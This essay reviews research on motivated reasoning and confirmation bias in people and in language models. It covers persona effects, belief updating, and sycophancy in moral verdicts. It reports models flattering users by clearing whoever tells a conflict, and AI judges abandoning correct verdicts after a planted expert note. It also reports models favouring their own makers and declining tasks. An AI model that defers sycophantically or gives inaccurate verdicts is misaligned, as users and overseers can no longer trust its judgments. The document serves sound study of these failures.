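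The experiments provide less evidence about how the bias arises. The emotions people reported explained very little of it. Among people who saw the death penalty as a matter of moral conviction, support for it seemed to affect unblinded ratings more strongly, but the experiment was too small to estimate this reliably. Blinding affected people's ratings more than their final beliefs. In the larger death-penalty experiment, doubters who had rated the study blind moved about a quarter of a point further towards its conclusion on a 7-point scale, but most of the other comparisons showed no reliable difference.

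### What counts as a prior for a moral claim

All these experiments concerned factual questions, such as whether the death penalty deters crime, but the Bayesian defence of a moral judge requires a probability for a moral claim, such as "eating meat is wrong". Anyone who thinks moral claims are true or false can read this probability as confidence that the claim is true. Someone who doesn't could read it as confidence that they would still accept the claim after hearing every relevant fact and argument. The arithmetic works under either reading, provided the judge uses the same number throughout.

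To justify unequal scrutiny, a judge's confidence in a moral claim has to rest on reasons for thinking it true. These can include arguments she has already examined, her judgments about similar cases, the views of people whose moral judgment she has reason to trust, and a strong intuition that survives reflection. The pleasure of eating meat and the awkwardness of disagreeing with one's family may explain why someone is confident that eating meat is permissible, but they give no reason to expect mistakes in the opposing arguments.

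Someone with a legitimate moral prior can be justified in rejecting an argument without knowing what is wrong with it. The conclusion of a logically valid argument is at least as probable as its premises all being true. Someone who gives the conclusion a probability of 10% therefore can't consistently give the combined premises more than that. She can say, "I think at least one of these premises is false, but I don't know which." The historian could say this about the defence of slavery. If she instead seized on a minor weakness and presented it as the reason for her disbelief, she would be rationalizing, in Schwitzgebel and Ellis's sense. She also shouldn't count "the conclusion is absurd" as a further fault, because her prior already accounts for that.

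Moral priors are harder to check than factual ones. Researchers can measure how often surprising scientific results fail to replicate, but nobody has a record of how often arguments for true moral conclusions contain flaws. The rates of 40% and 90% are invented, and a real judge would have to rely on her impression of the arguments she has read. If she scrutinized those arguments unequally, her impression will be too favourable to her side, and her 90% confidence will result partly from the bias it is supposed to excuse.

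Asking for a prior in advance can't remove this problem, but it limits how much unequal scrutiny the defence can excuse. Someone who says she is undecided about eating meat has no grounds for expecting more flaws on one side. If she had said she was 90% sure of her view, she could expect more hidden flaws in opposing arguments, but she would also have to be willing to fall well below 90% if she searched a good opposing argument carefully and found none.

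## Experiments in which language models weigh arguments and evidence

The effects of wishes and prior beliefs should be easier to separate in language models than in people, because a researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times in fresh conversations and change only one line of the prompt. That line might give the model a goal, a belief or a hint about someone else's opinion. Most experiments so far have changed only one of these, and some that report "confirmation bias" gave the model no goal.

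### Political studies rerun without a persona

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, followed the human experiments most closely. They took four published studies of political motivated reasoning, with 8,558 participants in all, and gave the same texts and questions to ten large language models (LLMs) from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen. Many of the models were small, and several were already old by 2026. None was given a *persona*, a description of a character to play.

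The original researchers had tried to change people's goals in several ways. In a study of a 2007 US energy law, participants agreed more with their party when they expected to have to justify their party affiliation afterwards, but expecting to justify their opinion of the law made no difference. In a study of oil drilling and an immigration bill, participants who read that the two parties were sharply divided moved towards their own party's position and judged the arguments in line with it.

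Pate and colleagues tested whether the conditions that raised or lowered people's support for a policy did the same for the models. They measured this with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. No model closely matched the human pattern. GPT-4o mini reached 0.53 on the energy law but averaged 0.24 across the four studies. Asking models to explain their answers did not produce the human pattern, and neither did demographic descriptions in the one study where the researchers tried them.

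In two of the studies, people and models also rated the arguments for and against a policy. On drilling and immigration, six models' ratings correlated moderately with people's, at 0.38 to 0.52. On tax cuts and an education bill, no model's ratings correlated reliably with people's. The models' ratings also predicted their own opinions less well than people's ratings predicted theirs. Among people, support for a policy correlated with how much stronger they found the arguments for it than those against it, at 0.79 and 0.90 in the two studies. For o3-mini, the most consistent model, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.66.

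Pate and colleagues conclude that models have limited ability to assess how strong arguments are. The models' disagreement with people's ratings is weak evidence for this, because the experiments had pushed some of those people towards biased ratings. The loose connection between the models' ratings and their own opinions is better evidence, although a model could, without contradicting itself, find an argument strong and still oppose the policy for other reasons.

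The models also often declined to answer. Only three of the ten gave enough answers in all four studies, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did not give enough in any. In the energy study, three models' refusals depended on which goal the prompt encouraged. If a cue makes a model refuse when it would otherwise have taken a side, comparing the remaining answers can miss the cue's effect.

Pate and colleagues tried to vary the models' motivation in this experiment, but had no separate evidence that they had succeeded. A Democrat who has to justify her party affiliation has a party to be loyal to, but a model without a persona may have none, in which case the same instruction gives it no reason to prefer either answer. The results show that these cues don't affect models as they affect people, but they don't show how a model would treat arguments if it did prefer one side.

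### Whether a persona creates a preference

Dash and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Persona-assigned large language models exhibit human-like motivated reasoning*. Pate and colleagues report that, in this study, giving models traits such as a political affiliation or a gender changed how they performed tasks in ways that resembled motivated reasoning. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer gave models legal roles, such as judge or prosecutor, and studied how the models summarized court decisions. Pate and colleagues suggest that any motives models show may depend heavily on the persona.

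A model told in its prompt that it is a Republican could find more faults in a study that supports gun control for several reasons. The persona may give the model a preference for one answer. It may also change what the model treats as likely, since Republicans more often doubt that gun control works. Or the model may just be writing what it expects a Republican to write, and it can accurately predict a biased person's judgment without reasoning in a biased way itself.

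If any lean that shifts with irrelevant information counts as a preference, the persona has created one in all three cases. Someone who relies on the model's verdict may not care which case applies. But imitation should stop when the model is asked for a fair assessment. To test whether it does, researchers could ask the model, in separate conversations, to predict how a Republican would rate the study and to rate it as accurately as possible while keeping the persona. A slant that appears only in the predictions would point to imitation. If the slant also appears in the ratings meant to be accurate, the persona has affected the assessment itself, though researchers would still have to measure the model's beliefs to learn whether a preference caused it.

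Models can also imitate people inaccurately. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) reports systematic biases in models' simulations of public opinion and warns against using such simulations without validation. A persona that reasons in a "human-like" way might be reproducing a stereotype of partisans.

A model's own preference should appear even when the model has not been given a persona, and might interfere with a role that conflicts with it. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes something like this in spoken conversations about feminism. Even without instructions to persuade, the model moved people towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough. When instructed to argue that feminism has gone too far, it hedged, steered away from the point and had less effect on people's opinions. The paper suggests a tension between the assigned position and a leaning from training, but the "too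 far" position may also have been harder to defend.

Such a leaning could be a belief about feminism rather than a wish. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports a leaning that is more plausibly a wish. In word-association tasks, models overwhelmingly matched positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than with those of competitors. These tasks don't show whether a model would also scrutinise an argument less when it favours the model's maker.

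A model's apparent political leaning may reflect a guess about the person asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), a hint that the questioner was a conservative Republican moved most answers to the right, while a hint that the questioner was a progressive Democrat hardly changed them, probably because the models already treated the questioner as left-leaning. With no hint, they identified the Democratic answer as the one the questioner preferred in 75% of cases, compared with 87% after the progressive hint.

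### Changing an answer about made-up words

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, studied belief when no preference is involved. They tested *defeasible reasoning*, which means drawing a conclusion that later information can overturn. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety can fly, and should withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. The test used invented words, such as "Kitylu" and "Atool", so that models couldn't answer from memory.

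Each conversation began with general rules and a hypothesis, then added one new fact at a time. After each fact, the model said whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and a program worked out the correct answer. One set of conversations used rules with exceptions, and the other used categories that pass their properties down to subcategories unless something blocks them.

To measure confirmation bias, Sadhu and colleagues looked at turns where the model had just answered "yes". They took its accuracy when the next fact supported the hypothesis and subtracted its accuracy when the next fact defeated it. Some of the resulting gaps, in percentage points, were:

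| Model | Rules with exceptions | Inherited properties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 1 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 48 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 | 18 |

Nine models were tested, one of them both with and without extended thinking, and 17 of the 19 tests showed a statistically significant bias. On questions about rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 was correct only 3.5% of the time when a new fact made its previous answer wrong.

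Models could produce these gaps by repeating their earlier answers, without weighing the evidence or judging opposing facts more harshly. A model that always repeated "yes" would get every supporting fact right and every defeating fact wrong, for a gap of 100 points. GPT-5.1 comes close to this on rules with exceptions, but its much smaller gap on inherited properties shows that it doesn't always repeat itself. The experiment compared facts according to what the model already believed, and that belief was only its previous answer about things it had no reason to care about.

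Extended thinking, in which a model writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, nearly removed the bias in Qwen3-32B. This effect may not be general, since GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and had a gap of 67 points on rules with exceptions.

The order of the questions also mattered in the conversations about rules with exceptions, where models first said whether the hypothesis was true and then whether the latest fact had strengthened it, weakened it or made no difference. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the defeating facts as weakening the hypothesis, but gave the right answer about the hypothesis only 20% of the time. It seemed to identify the contrary evidence without using it to answer the first question.

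Sadhu and colleagues then reversed the order of the two questions. Without extended thinking, Qwen3-32B recognized only 41% of defeating facts as weakening, down from 80%, and its bias gap grew from 67 to 82 points. A larger Gemma model showed no bias in the original order, with a gap of −1, but had a gap of 26 points in the reversed order, so testing only the original order would have missed its bias. The researchers think answering the question about the hypothesis first helps a model work through the rules. This is plausible for a model that doesn't write out its reasoning, because its earlier answer is the only written work it can build on.

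The order of the evidence can also affect a model's judgment. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one strong piece of evidence at different positions among ten pieces and compared how much it changed a model's stated probability when it came first and when it came later. Thinking reduced this difference.

Thinking seems to help less when models have to choose which evidence to look for. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted a 1960 experiment by Peter Wason. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples, telling them whether each one fit. Many guessed something too specific, such as "goes up by two", and tested only triples that matched their guess. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so those triples always fit and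 couldn't show that the guess was too narrow.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave 11 models a similar game with up to 45 turns and measured the ratio of tests that went against the model's current guess to tests that fitted it. A higher ratio means more attempts to prove the guess wrong. Thinking raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% but lowered its ratio from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen models changed in the same way. Qwen3-32B therefore became less inclined to look for opposing facts in this test, although it had become almost even-handed with the facts it was given in Sadhu and colleagues' test.

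Prompts that psychologists had developed for people raised the thinking models' average success rate from 42% to 56%. In one, the player has to propose a triple that is the opposite of the previous one in some respect. In another, the player looks for two rules at once, the hidden rule and the rule that covers everything else. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that testing cases that fit a guess isn't always a sign of bias, because it can expose a guess that is too broad. In their game, though, the hidden rules were generally broad, so the models were more likely to guess too narrowly.

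### Replies that had changed someone's mind

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and mark the replies that change their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't. They had eight models play the poster, read one reply at a time and answer whether it had changed their view.

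The models disagreed with the real poster in 41% to 46% of cases, when coin tosses would have disagreed in 50%. They made different kinds of error, though. Since half the replies had succeeded, the published figures work out as follows:

| Model | Successful replies it rejected | Unsuccessful replies it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 62% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 43% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 75% |

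When the researchers asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight predicted more rejections of the successful replies and fewer acceptances of the unsuccessful ones than when they played the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite predicted that the poster would reject 76% of the successful replies and accept only 17% of the others. Chen and colleagues suspect that sycophancy explains the difference, because a model playing the poster receives the reply as a message from the user and tends to give in. The people and replies were the same in both tasks, so the difference also suggests that playing a character involves more than predicting what the character would do.

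Calling these errors "wrong" acceptances and rejections assumes that the poster reacted correctly, but people can accept or reject a reply for bad reasons. The experiment used the poster's own words to assign each model a belief, and varied whether the model took the poster's position or an observer's, but it did not give the models a goal. Because every reply opposed the assigned belief, the results can't show whether a model would have judged supporting arguments less strictly. *MillStone* (2025) is better suited to that question because it gives models human-written arguments for one side, for both sides equally, or in a three-to-one ratio.

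Almost 45% of the posts made value judgments, such as claims about what is moral, and models agreed with people about as often on these as on factual claims. The wording of the arguments mattered more than the type of claim. Long original posts made models much harder to persuade, an effect more than three times as strong as in people. Models also favoured replies that reused the post's vocabulary, whereas people preferred replies with new content. If two supposedly matched arguments differed in these ways, a model could appear to favour one verdict when it was only reacting to style.

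### A false hint to a judge that can check the facts

Developers increasingly use language models to judge whether other AI systems have completed a task. Some of these judges can run code, query databases and inspect files. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether being able to check the facts protects a judge from a misleading hint.

In one case, an AI system had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and gave the work a score of 0.99. The researchers then added a note to the judge's prompt saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and found some requirements unmet. The judge again confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but it lowered the score to 0.70 and failed the work.

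Brown and colleagues repeated this with four judges on five sets of tasks that had known answers. They took the majority of each judge's three verdicts on an item without a note, then did the same with a note that contradicted that majority. The note overturned up to 40% of the initially correct verdicts. Even an offhand remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the task overturned about 10%.

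Other models compared each overturned verdict with the judge's original run to find what had gone wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually erred by deferring to the note. In 75% of Opus's cases and 67% of Sonnet's, the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it to agree with the note. The two other judges more often stopped checking too early or invented evidence. The Claude judges also changed more correct verdicts when they investigated for longer, perhaps partly because harder cases take longer and leave more room for doubt.

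The effect depended partly on the note's wording. A note stating that a fault was present influenced Sonnet 4.6 far more than one asking it to check for the fault. Confident statements influenced it more than tentative ones, and an expert's opinion influenced it more than another AI judge's. A note that named an expert but made no claim had about as much effect as an irrelevant note of the same length.

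Brown and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but only the prompt's suggestion varied, and the judge had no stake in the result. Some deference to the note would be reasonable, since the judge could not know that the researchers had chosen it to contradict the judge's verdict. But if the judge is 99% sure after checking the database, and an expert who is right four times in five disagrees, the judge should still be 96% sure. Reversing the verdict therefore gives the note far too much weight.

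On four of the five sets of tasks, a note claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than one claiming success. This may reflect how the tasks work more than a preference for verdicts of failure, since missing a single requirement is enough to fail.

The note overturned 18% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and corrected 30% of its incorrect ones. Adding a one-line instruction not to trust earlier reviews reduced these shares to 5% and 12%, respectively. A test that counted only harmful changes would overstate the instruction's benefit.

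Letting a judge hear a debate may not solve the problem either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helps people correct their verdicts but doesn't help weaker models correct theirs.

### Changing only the conclusion

None of these experiments tested models the way Lord and colleagues tested people, by keeping a study's method the same, reversing its result and asking how good the method was. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*. They assembled 27,756 persuasive arguments on matters of opinion, harmful claims and misinformation, controlling which side each argument took, and had models rate how persuasive the arguments were.

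The models rated arguments in line with the beliefs they had acquired in training. A bare assertion that agreed with those beliefs scored higher than a well-made argument against them, even when the models were told to judge only the rhetoric. Zahraei and colleagues also used pairs of arguments that differed only in their subject, much as Uhlmann and colleagues had changed only the victim's name. These pairs revealed biases in models that would have refused to answer a direct question.

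Changing the subject of an argument can change how plausible it is. "Cigarettes are harmless" and "apples are harmless" differ by one word, but someone judging their truth should treat them very differently. The models were told to judge only rhetoric, and the quality of the writing doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, so a difference in plausibility mostly doesn't justify different judgments. The study is therefore good evidence that models let their beliefs affect judgments that shouldn't depend on them. It compared arguments according to what the models believed, but didn't test whether they wanted either conclusion to be true.

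In 88% of the failures that the researchers analysed, the model failed because its belief had inflated a rating. If that means the model overrated arguments that agreed with its beliefs, its main problem was leniency. By contrast, the people in Celniker and Ditto's death-penalty experiment marked down unwelcome results much more than they marked up welcome ones.

When a model's beliefs affect how it rates arguments, any errors in those beliefs also affect the ratings. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) found that models answered economic questions more accurately when the correct answer suited one side of politics. A model that rated economic arguments by whether it agreed with them would show the same bias in its ratings.

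Results on simple logic puzzles suggest that some models can keep belief out of a judgment. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) gave 14 models arguments whose logic either agreed or conflicted with common sense. Twelve were more accurate when the two agreed, and the average difference across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points. The difference was 47 points for the small Llama 3.2 3B but less than one point for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B. Validity has a definite answer that a model can work out, so success on these puzzles may not carry over to judging how strong a moral argument is.

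Two other experiments changed a single feature of a text, though neither tested whether the conclusion was welcome. University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* describes a study in which models judged identical texts differently depending on who had supposedly written them, with a strong bias against Chinese authors. It recommends asking for a judgment both with the source named and with it hidden. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) altered papers' results or conclusions to break their reasoning, and checked whether models' reviews changed. A model could fail that test by missing faults equally often in arguments on every side.

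When a model writes both halves of a matched argument pair, its own leaning can make one half better than the other before anyone judges them. In *The AI's Poker Face*, the model argued less coherently for the side it seemed to disagree with. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured four models' beliefs and then had them argue both sides. In that study, however, a model acting as judge rated the arguments that contradicted the writer's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

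## Experiments that push a model's moral verdict in opposite directions

Researchers can also test a model's standards by pushing its verdict equally hard in opposite directions and comparing how far it moves each way. This doesn't require the model to rate the strength of an argument. Suppose a model leans towards the verdict that eating meat is wrong. If telling it that most people agree strengthens that verdict, but telling it that most people disagree changes nothing, the model is applying a double standard, unless there is some reason to trust one remark more. Many of these pushes contain no argument, so they show which way a verdict moves more easily, not how thoroughly the model checked for faults.

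### Equal pushes in both directions

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five families of models which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old people. Each model chose without a cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with the same cue favouring the other. The seven kinds of cue included the user's own preference, a survey result, and an appeal to what a good AI assistant would do.

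Percentages can make equal pushes look unequal. A model that saves the young 80% of the time can rise by only 20 points but fall by 80. Blandfort and colleagues therefore compare changes in the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, a rise from 80% to 90% is as large as a fall from 80% to 64%, because the odds change by a factor of 2.25 in both cases. Under Bayes' rule, equally strong evidence for or against a claim also shifts the log odds by equal amounts, although how often a model picks an option isn't the same as how confident it is.

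A cue shifted the models' choices by 15 percentage points on average, while repeating the question without a cue shifted them by about 1 point. In 44% of the cases where a model had shown no detectable preference between the groups without a cue, it was still significantly easier to push one way than the other, so a test without cues can miss this asymmetry.

Some cues backfired, moving the model away from the group they favoured. When a model already preferred one group, 26% of the significant effects of cues against that preference were backfires, compared with 13% for cues supporting it. Lack of room on the scale can't explain the difference, because backfires from opposing cues strengthened the preference, and a strong preference has less room to grow than to shrink. The pattern looks like a defence of the existing verdict.

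But the pattern didn't hold in questions about social stereotypes and everyday dilemmas, where models with stronger preferences were easier to push away from them. For example, when models had to choose, they tended to link bad traits with poor people, yet cues against this stereotype moved them more than cues in favour of it. Training against stereotypes may be the reason. The models also differed greatly. Without reasoning, 75% of GPT-5.2's significant effects in the life-saving task were backfires, while DeepSeek had almost none.

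### Pushes towards and away from a benchmark's answer

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested whether models can tell a helpful push from a harmful one. Kim and Flanigan gave nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two possible answers, then asked again with a note saying that experts or most people favoured one answer. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a set of moral scenarios with agreed labels, which they used as a reference point rather than as moral truth.

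They compared how often a push towards the benchmark's answer corrected a wrong answer with how often a push away from it made a model abandon a right one. A ratio above 1 means that helpful pushes worked more often. With strongly worded notes, the results were:

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, nine-model average | 40% | 32% | 1.58 |
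| Moral questions, nine-model average | 37% | 37% | 1.04 |
| Factual questions, GPT-4o | 21% | 6% | 3.26 |
| Moral questions, GPT-4o | 15% | 13% | 1.17 |

(The average ratios are averages of the nine models' own ratios.)

Models with more factual knowledge were more selective about factual pressure, with a correlation of 0.82. Moral questions showed no such trend, and every model's ratio was between 0.92 and 1.17. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models don't distinguish between directions of moral pressure, and that greater capability doesn't help.

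A simpler explanation is that the models agreed with the moral labels only 50.3% of the time before any push, which is no better than guessing. The labels therefore divided each model's moral answers into "right" and "wrong" almost at random, so pushing against either group should change about the same number of answers, whether or not the model can recognize good moral advice. Even GPT-4o scored 48.6%, so the low agreement may come partly from the labels or from how the researchers turned the scenarios into two-option questions.

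Models in the same experiment were easier to sway on moral questions than on factual ones even when they seemed sure, and this result doesn't depend on the labels being right. Among answers given with over 90% confidence, harmful pushes overturned 41% of the moral ones and 19% of the factual ones. Asking models to reason briefly first raised both kinds of moral change to about 51%, and telling them to ignore outside opinion lowered both to about 17%. Fewer changes therefore don't necessarily mean that a model is better at judging when to change its answer.

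Uncertainty may explain much of the selectivity on factual questions. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral stories. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's reply to the model's verdict, since models sometimes change their answers just because someone asks again. Across ten of the models, an opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where the model's own answers had varied than on stories where they never had. An opposing opinion didn't move the eleventh model, Claude Opus 5, on either kind of story.

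Models are probably less sure of the facts they get wrong than of the facts they get right. If so, pushes against wrong answers will succeed more often, even if the model never checks whether the push is correct. On moral questions whose labels are unrelated to the model's views, confidence doesn't differ in this way, so it can't make the model selective.

Huang and Zhang also replaced each model's usual verdict in the conversation with one it had rarely given. Most models tended to return to their usual verdict almost regardless of what the user said. If a comparison of pushes towards and away from a verdict doesn't account for this, a push towards the model's usual verdict will seem far more persuasive than it is.

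Kim and Flanigan always pushed against the answer the model had just given. Their experiment can therefore show whether a model gives up good and bad verdicts equally easily, but not whether it protects its own verdict.

### Arguments near to and far from the model's own view

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, started from each model's own judgment rather than a benchmark's answers. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and recorded the probability each model assigned to each position on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer option A) to 7 (strongly prefer option B). They then reminded each model of its answer and presented an argument for a position on the other side.

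Most models accepted nearby positions much more readily than distant ones. When the argument was for a position one or two steps away, models closed 30% to 50% of the gap. At four or more steps, they closed only 7% to 24%. In 157 trials at those distances, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never raised the probability it gave to the exact position argued for. DeepSeek-V3.2, however, adopted distant positions more readily than near ones.

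To check whether the arguments for distant positions were just worse, Wang and Koch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the persuasiveness and clarity of all 546 arguments without telling it how far each was from the model's view. Adjusting for these ratings and a few other features changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3% to 19%. The check would be more convincing with human raters, since Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the models tested and may share the others' leanings.

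A model that weighs arguments fairly can still seem to accept an argument for a nearby position and reject one for a distant position. Suppose each argument multiplies the odds of the position it supports by ten. A nearby position that starts at 20% should rise to about 71%, but a distant one that starts at 0.1% should rise only to about 1%. Wang and Koch think the resistance looks "inherited rather than rational", a copy of human habits such as motivated reasoning, but that conclusion goes too far for the effect of distance.

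Their other experiments are harder to explain this way. In one, the prompt presented a position the model hadn't chosen and attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o came to favour the position over its original answer in 91% of trials when the prompt described it as GPT-4o's own earlier answer, 44% when it was the user's and 17% when it was another AI's. The word "your" accounted for most of this effect. Models can therefore defend a verdict they never reached because the prompt presents it as theirs. Newer models adopted the supposed earlier answer much less often, in 12% to 42% of trials.

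Wang and Koch also varied how many others disagreed with a model. The model gave its view, read arguments from three copies of itself, each assigned a position by the researchers, and judged again. In two weaker models, confidence fell steadily as more copies disagreed. Five stronger models kept or increased their confidence even when two of the three copies disagreed, and three of these five were more confident in that case than when all three copies agreed with them. The probability GPT-4o gave its original position rose by 0.27 when one copy agreed and two disagreed, but by only 0.13 when all three agreed.

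If the arguments were equally good, two against one should not strengthen a view more than three in favour. This result is the best sign in the study that a model was defending its own verdict. But the opposing copies were assigned their positions and may have argued them badly, and a weak case against a view can make the view look stronger. Rating those arguments blind, as the researchers did in the distance experiment, would help to rule out this explanation.

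### When narrators blame or defend themselves

Two remarks that push a verdict in opposite directions can look equally strong but carry different amounts of evidence. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They added to each story a short remark that pushed blame towards or away from the narrator, and had four models judge who was at fault.

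Remarks against the narrator mostly shifted verdicts against them, as expected. These remarks included self-criticism, such as "I feel like I messed up here", and reports that other people blamed the narrator. Reports of blame had the largest effect, increasing the share of verdicts that held the narrator solely at fault by 4.3 percentage points. Adding the self-defence "I don't think I did anything wrong here" backfired, increasing that share by 1.9 points.

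In one story, a man whose girlfriend became anxious from caffeine questioned her decision to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models initially said that nobody was at fault. When the man insisted that he had done nothing wrong, three models blamed him. One now called him "paternalistic", although his actions had not changed.

A judge has good reason to give self-criticism more weight than self-defence, because people have an interest in clearing themselves. Suppose that 60% of narrators at fault claim to have done nothing wrong, and so do 60% of blameless narrators, so the claim is no evidence either way. If 30% of narrators at fault admit to a mistake, but only 10% of blameless ones do, an admission should triple the odds that the narrator is at fault.

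This justifies ignoring self-defence, but not blaming people for it. Blaming them would be justified only if people at fault insisted on their innocence more often than blameless people do. Perhaps they do, since refusing to consider that you were wrong can itself be a fault in a quarrel. In the story about tea, the edit also removed the man's closing question about whether he was in the wrong, which made him seem less willing to listen. The models may have been responding to that change.

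Adding that the other person had "done this kind of thing before" was the most effective way to shift blame away from the narrator, while saying "I did nothing wrong" backfired. If the models were consistently discounting self-serving testimony, they should have discounted both remarks, since the narrator has just as much reason to make either one. But the first remark makes a factual claim and the second only gives an opinion, so the models may have had a reason to treat them differently. Researchers could test this by having a neutral witness make each remark. If the models discount what narrators say because narrators have an interest in the outcome, "the narrator did nothing wrong" should not backfire when a witness says it.

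The way researchers asked for a verdict affected the results more than any of these remarks did. When they gave the models only the story, without asking for a judgment, the share of responses that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. The models often offered support and practical advice instead.

### One conflict told from both sides

The person who describes a conflict and asks for a verdict is usually the user, so a model may take their side to please them. ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Myra Cheng and colleagues, tests this by presenting the same conflict from each person's point of view. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong seems to be agreeing with whoever is asking. According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, Cheng and colleagues found that models affirmed both sides in nearly half of such cases.

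Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, give newer figures, from data they collected in May 2026. They used 1,000 pairs of stories in which the Reddit forum had cleared the original narrator, and each model had to answer either "at fault" or "not at fault". They tested the models both through the programming interfaces that developers use and through the apps and websites that the public uses. The models cleared both people in the following shares of pairs:

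| Model | Programming interface | Public app or website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models cleared both people more often in their public chatbot versions than through their programming interfaces, while DeepSeek did so less often. Companies often add instructions to make the public versions warmer, which may explain the increase, but the study couldn't test this. Most research uses the programming interfaces, so its results may not apply to the chatbots that most people talk to.

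Clearing both people isn't always inconsistent. In one pair that Klem and Peters print, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether it was wrong to go. A fair judge could say that she was entitled to go and that the teenager was entitled to be annoyed. The stories also describe her evening differently, and a judge who has only one of them can't know what it leaves out. The teenager mentions drinks at a sports bar, while the mother mentions a "much-needed night" with coworkers.

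A model might also clear both people because it clears almost everyone, without siding with either. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on three small open models at different stages of training. The finished version of one model, Tülu 3, cleared both people in 99.7% of pairs. It also cleared 99.4% of narrators whom the forum had judged to be at fault, so it was giving nearly everyone the same answer. Even a model that ignored the stories and randomly said "not at fault" two-thirds of the time would clear both people in about 45% of pairs.

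Researchers could separate these explanations by reporting how often a model blames both people and adding a version told by an uninvolved observer. A model that excuses everyone will clear the same people when the observer tells the story, while one that sides with the user will change its verdict depending on who tells it.

### Whose preference a test measures

A model's tendency to side with the user can affect how it assesses an argument as well as its final verdict. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that models gave the same argument more positive feedback when the user said they liked it and more negative feedback when the user said they disliked it. This is asymmetric scrutiny, but it follows the user's preference rather than one of the model's own.

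Many researchers blamed sycophancy on preference training, which trains models on people's ratings of answers, because people often like to hear that they are right. Yang and colleagues later measured sycophancy before and after this stage in their three models. On three benchmarks, models that had learned only from example conversations already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. The example conversations may be partly responsible, although many of them were written by larger models that had been through preference training themselves.

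A model that resists one kind of pressure from users may give in to another. Huang and Zhang compared users who stated the opposite verdict with users who only questioned the model's answer. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often than in the control when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned its answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13 points with a stated opinion and 22 with questioning. Across ten models, the effect of one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to the effect of the other, so a single sycophancy score can't capture both.

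Reasoning doesn't have a consistent effect either. In Blandfort and colleagues' life-saving task, reasoning reduced the influence of social pressure, including the user's stated preference, by about 65%, but more than tripled the influence of examples showing which group to save, apparently because models treated the examples as evidence of what the task required. In Kim and Flanigan's experiment with older models, reasoning made the models defer to expert and majority opinion more often.

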